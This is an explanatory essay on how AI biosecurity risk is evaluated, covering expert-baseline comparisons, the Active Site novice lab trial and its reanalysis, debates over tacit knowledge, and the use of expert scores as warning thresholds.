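Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the last part of the argument as a formula. The expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm each success causes. To get the probability of success, they divide an attempt into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply together the probability of succeeding at each stage given success at the earlier ones.

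Anterola and colleagues argue that long-form questions about biological threats mostly test planning, where the main barrier is information. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill. If everything after planning succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, perfect planning can't raise the overall chance of success above 1 in 1,000. Improvements in planning also have less effect as its success rate rises. Going from 10% to 100% multiplies the overall chance by ten, but going from 90% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.1. Anterola and colleagues consider models already close to the ceiling on the long-form questions, so a higher score would change their estimate of the risk very little.

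They also warn that simple multiplication can understate the risk, because some stages have more than one route. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

### Why the better protocol can still fail

The same multiplication applies within a single protocol. Suppose a protocol has ten steps, all of which must work, and each step of the expert's version works 90% of the time. The whole protocol then works 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If each step of the model's version works 93% of the time, the whole protocol works about 48% of the time. A perfectly accurate grader would give the model's version a win rate of 100%, even though that version would fail more often than it worked.

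A third protocol might have nine nearly perfect steps and one that can't work. Its steps work 89% of the time on average, almost the same as the expert's, but the protocol never works. Graders who judge general quality could easily rate it highly.

The outcome depends on who uses the protocol. The table adds two hypothetical users. One makes three independent attempts. The other is skilled and makes only one attempt, but notices and fixes half of the failures at each step.

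| Reliability of the ten steps | One attempt | At least one success in three attempts | One attempt by a skilled user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 35% | 72% | 60% |
| 93% each | 48% | 86% | 70% |
| 99% for nine, 0% for one | 0% | 0% | 48% |

Repeated attempts make up for bad luck but not for a wrong instruction. A skilled user can sometimes correct the instruction, and in this example the user's skill matters more than whether the expert or the model wrote the protocol. A specialist who mentally makes the same corrections while grading would overestimate how well a beginner would do.

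Users also have to decide what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which a comparison of finished protocols doesn't test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss this. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), AI agents received real laboratory records up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The criteria came from what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but sensible choice. Still, the agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing the next one.

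### When novices took models into the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which tested whether novices could turn models' advice into successful laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 77 of its 153 novices to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

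The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

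Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could therefore have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

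Less demanding measures slightly favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

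The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The work was easier than a real project in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they also could not study at home or ask other people for help, and they had only eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that did well on tests helped participants little. Specialists write most test questions in technical terms, while beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

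#### Wrong advice in the transcripts

A reanalysis in November 2026 found another reason: the models often gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND compared participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that required no practical skill, in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a collection and decided how to join them.

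The original analysis made the shortage of practical skill in the group with models look more serious than it was. It counted 56 people in that group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them made the correct product. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. When the team checked which pieces and methods people had used in their last attempt, only 29 could have succeeded.

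| Counted as ready for the practical work | People | People who then succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested the right pieces (original analysis) | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Used the right pieces and method (reanalysis) | 29 | 12 | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate of how often the practical work succeeds, because those who chose wrongly might also have been worse at lab work. If they were equally capable, correct advice could have raised successes from 12 to about 25 among the 60 people who requested any materials. The trial allowed unlimited attempts, but repeating the work with the wrong pieces of DNA would not have helped.

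According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also handled poorly written questions much worse, and beginners often write such questions. The team expects that trials with newer models could find a larger benefit. That is reasonable, but better advice improves only part of the process, and the other two core tasks could still stop people.

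Other research also gives reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer and older models. They classify 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that the effect has largely disappeared in current models, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings described failures that no longer occur in newer models. The results of a trial with people may stay valid for longer, since people's practical skills do not improve with each new model.

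### How strong a barrier is inexperience?

The dispute over the trial is partly about tacit knowledge. A better text will help beginners only a little if they fail mainly because they lack practical skill, but a model that writes better protocols could make a large difference if bad instructions are the main problem.

Ho and Berg describe sceptics' argument that some laboratory skills come only from practice, and that neither written tests nor plan-writing trials measure them. The sceptics also point out that biological work requires repeated physical testing, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. One sceptic they quote accepts that AI could help with design but calls the move to physical work "a significant pinch point."

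Ho and Berg think this argument has some force, but that manual skill may matter less than it implies. Expert virologists do not seem to treat manual skill as more important than other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is also judgement rather than manual skill, so a model can have it and pass it on in words. Many people already have access to a laboratory.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They wrote it with SecureBio colleagues who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions, or to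 diagnose a failure that nobody has described, can take years.

They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, for which training material is widely available, and that many protocols tolerate some mistakes. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 and about 7,500 students enter an international engineering biology competition each year. These numbers show that many people can learn the skills, but are weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most of these people had teachers.

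The trial by Hong and colleagues supports parts of both arguments. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the people with only the internet managed it, as Jia and colleagues would predict. But so few people could measure small volumes accurately at the start that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day. After eight weeks, about 94% of participants had not completed the core sequence. Some of them failed because they chose the wrong DNA, so not every failure is evidence that practical skill is a barrier.

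Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn techniques such as sterile work more easily from a demonstration than from text. This supports the sceptics' view that text has limits, but it also suggests that beginners can pick up some practical knowledge without a teacher. Inexperience could therefore be a weak barrier even if models do little to lower it. In that case, the danger would be greater than the sceptics think, but models would not be the main cause.

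How much we can infer about hazard from a blinded comparison depends on whether Jia and colleagues or the sceptics are right. If Jia and colleagues are right, more people could carry out a good protocol once they had one, so the quality of the text would matter more, whereas on the sceptics' view a model could write flawless protocols and change very little. Even then, the practical obstacles may not last. Anterola and colleagues describe AI systems that guide people through laboratory work in real time, and automated laboratories that do some of the work. They treat the protection that practical obstacles provide as an assumption that evaluators need to keep checking.

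### Ruling danger out and establishing it

Expert baselines were most useful when models still fell short of them. In a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, explains that companies could once cite scores below the expert baseline to help rule out risks. Models now beat experts on most of the tests, so their scores no longer help rule out risks, but they don't establish that a model is dangerous either.

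A test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. A model that can't find an obvious mistake in a harmless protocol is unlikely to guide a beginner through weeks of difficult work. If the model does find the mistake, it may still be unable to give that guidance, because finding the mistake is easier.

Some invented numbers show how uneven the evidence is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give novices dangerous help. A model that could do so would pass an easy test 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 60% of the time.

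| Result of the easy test | Chance that the model could give dangerous help |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| The model fails | About 3% |
| The model passes | About 28% |

A failure would nearly rule out that the model is hazardous, but a pass would barely change the evaluator's estimate. As harmless models improve, even that small effect disappears. If harmless models passed 95% of the time, the same rate as hazardous ones, the estimated chance that the model is hazardous would stay at 20% whether it passed or failed.

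A blinded comparison with specialists is a poor way to rule out that a model could help novices, because beating a specialist may not be easier than helping a novice. A model might lose every comparison with a plant biologist who transforms chloroplasts each month and still write a protocol good enough for a student to follow. Losing would be reassuring only if graders also found that most of the model's protocols contained errors a beginner could not fix, and if the evaluator was confident that the model had no active safeguards and was performing as well as it could.

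Righetti argues that developers need randomised trials like Active Site's to establish a danger, but that these take too long to run before each release. Companies released four new frontier models during Active Site's trial. He suggests running trials perhaps twice a year to check what the faster tests mean. Finding people who can run such trials is a harder problem than paying for them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and he puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and that of another biology benchmark at $2.9 million.

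A trial that finds no benefit can't rule out danger by itself, either, because the result depends on both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. Righetti notes that people may need months to learn to use a model well or to build tools around it. He therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

### Expert scores as alarm lines

Some evaluators use expert scores as thresholds that trigger extra precautions when a model reaches them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes such thresholds as early warnings, called "yellow lines", and reserves "red lines" for risks that should stop development or release. An expert score is easy to explain, and a developer can set it as the threshold before testing a model. But it only measures how specialists did on a particular test, and a model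 may become dangerous at a lower or higher score.

The laboratory's threshold for finding and fixing errors in protocols is the experts' average error rate on two tests. Experts scored 38.4% on one and 79.0% on the other, so the threshold is 41.3%. Because the threshold is an average, a model that scored 60% on both tests would cross it with an error rate of 40%, even though it trailed the experts by 19 points on the second test.

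The line for hazardous knowledge also averages in how often a model refuses harmful requests. It combines a 60.5% expert score on one knowledge test, an assumed expert level of 80% on another, and an 80% refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests. A model that scored 70% and 82% on the knowledge tests and refused every harmful request would outscore the experts on both tests but stay on the safe side of the line. That result is reasonable for a model with its safeguards in place, but would be misleading if someone removed them.

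On its own, the 60.5% expert score wouldn't help a developer decide which models need extra protection, because every model tested scored above it. The lowest model score was 71.6%, and even a Qwen model with only seven billion parameters scored 73.5%. The expert score came from only two experts, who answered without looking anything up.

Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It calls the lines a "preliminary reference" and says that developers need detailed threat modelling to set informative ones. It also warns that its tests could underestimate the risk because it made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities. It adds that high scores may not translate into real help.

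Newer models have also passed higher warning thresholds. SecureBio reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later GPT-5.5, outscored every specialist on the Virology Capabilities Test. By spring 2026, then, models would have crossed a threshold set at the best specialist's score.

A warning based on comparison with experts can also come too late, if weaker advice is already enough to help a beginner, or too early, if the obstacle is a lack of equipment or practical skill.

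Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level scores as necessary but not sufficient for raising an alarm. They would raise one only if specialists estimated that a model substantially increased the chance of success, for example by a factor of two, and that most of the increase came at the stages that now stop people. They concede that nobody has produced these estimates, so developers can't yet use this standard.

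Anthropic has run trials that compare the protocols people write with and without its models. According to Anterola and colleagues, protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of a warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the results had no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. A warning level based on uplift is at least tied to what people gain from a model, although these trials still ended with a written protocol.

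Until better thresholds exist, an expert score is useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test. A developer whose model exceeds it could have specialists check the protocols for errors that would make them fail, then pay for a laboratory trial with a harmless task. The developer would not have to treat the score itself as settling whether the model is hazardous.

### Matching experts and novel weapons

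The higher thresholds in companies' safety frameworks concern novel weapons, and "expert" means something different there. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by an industry body for AI safety, distinguishes lowering the barriers to advanced biology from raising the ceiling on how much harm someone could do. A model that writes established protocols as well as a specialist mainly lowers barriers. It would raise the ceiling only if it contributed something that specialists don't already know how to do.

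Anthropic's earlier wording shows why helping experts is too low a standard. Anterola and colleagues report that its threshold in April 2026 covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond past catastrophes. Anthropic said that, read literally, "many models already" gave such significant help, but that this was not the risk it had in mind. It revised the threshold to cover models that could replace scarce specialists.

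Most expert baselines don't represent those specialists, so beating a group's average is little evidence that a model could replace them. Graders would also struggle to judge novel work. They can compare a petunia protocol with methods they know, but they may reject an unfamiliar idea that would work or approve one that wouldn't.

Models have mixed results on more original work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, which describes the *ABC-Bench* results, reports that models consistently matched or beat biologists on well-documented technical procedures. The models did so less reliably on tasks that required biological creativity, and they could not complete the whole process without people. The 41% scores on *LabBench* also suggest that agents have trouble deciding what to try next.

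Those scores may understate what a model could do for an expert. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. A specialist could supply such hints, notice mistakes and carry out the laboratory work. The quality of a model's ideas could therefore matter more for a capable team than for beginners, who get stuck at later steps. Righetti wants researchers to start testing such teams now, although they are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs stricter oversight.

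A blinded comparison can do more to rule out the higher threshold than the lower one. Writing a better research plan than an ordinary specialist is easier than replacing one of the best in the world. If a model loses badly at harmless research planning, despite a serious effort to draw out its abilities, it probably can't replace a scarce specialist on a dangerous project. If it wins, the evaluator would still need to compare it with stronger specialists and check whether its plans work in the laboratory.
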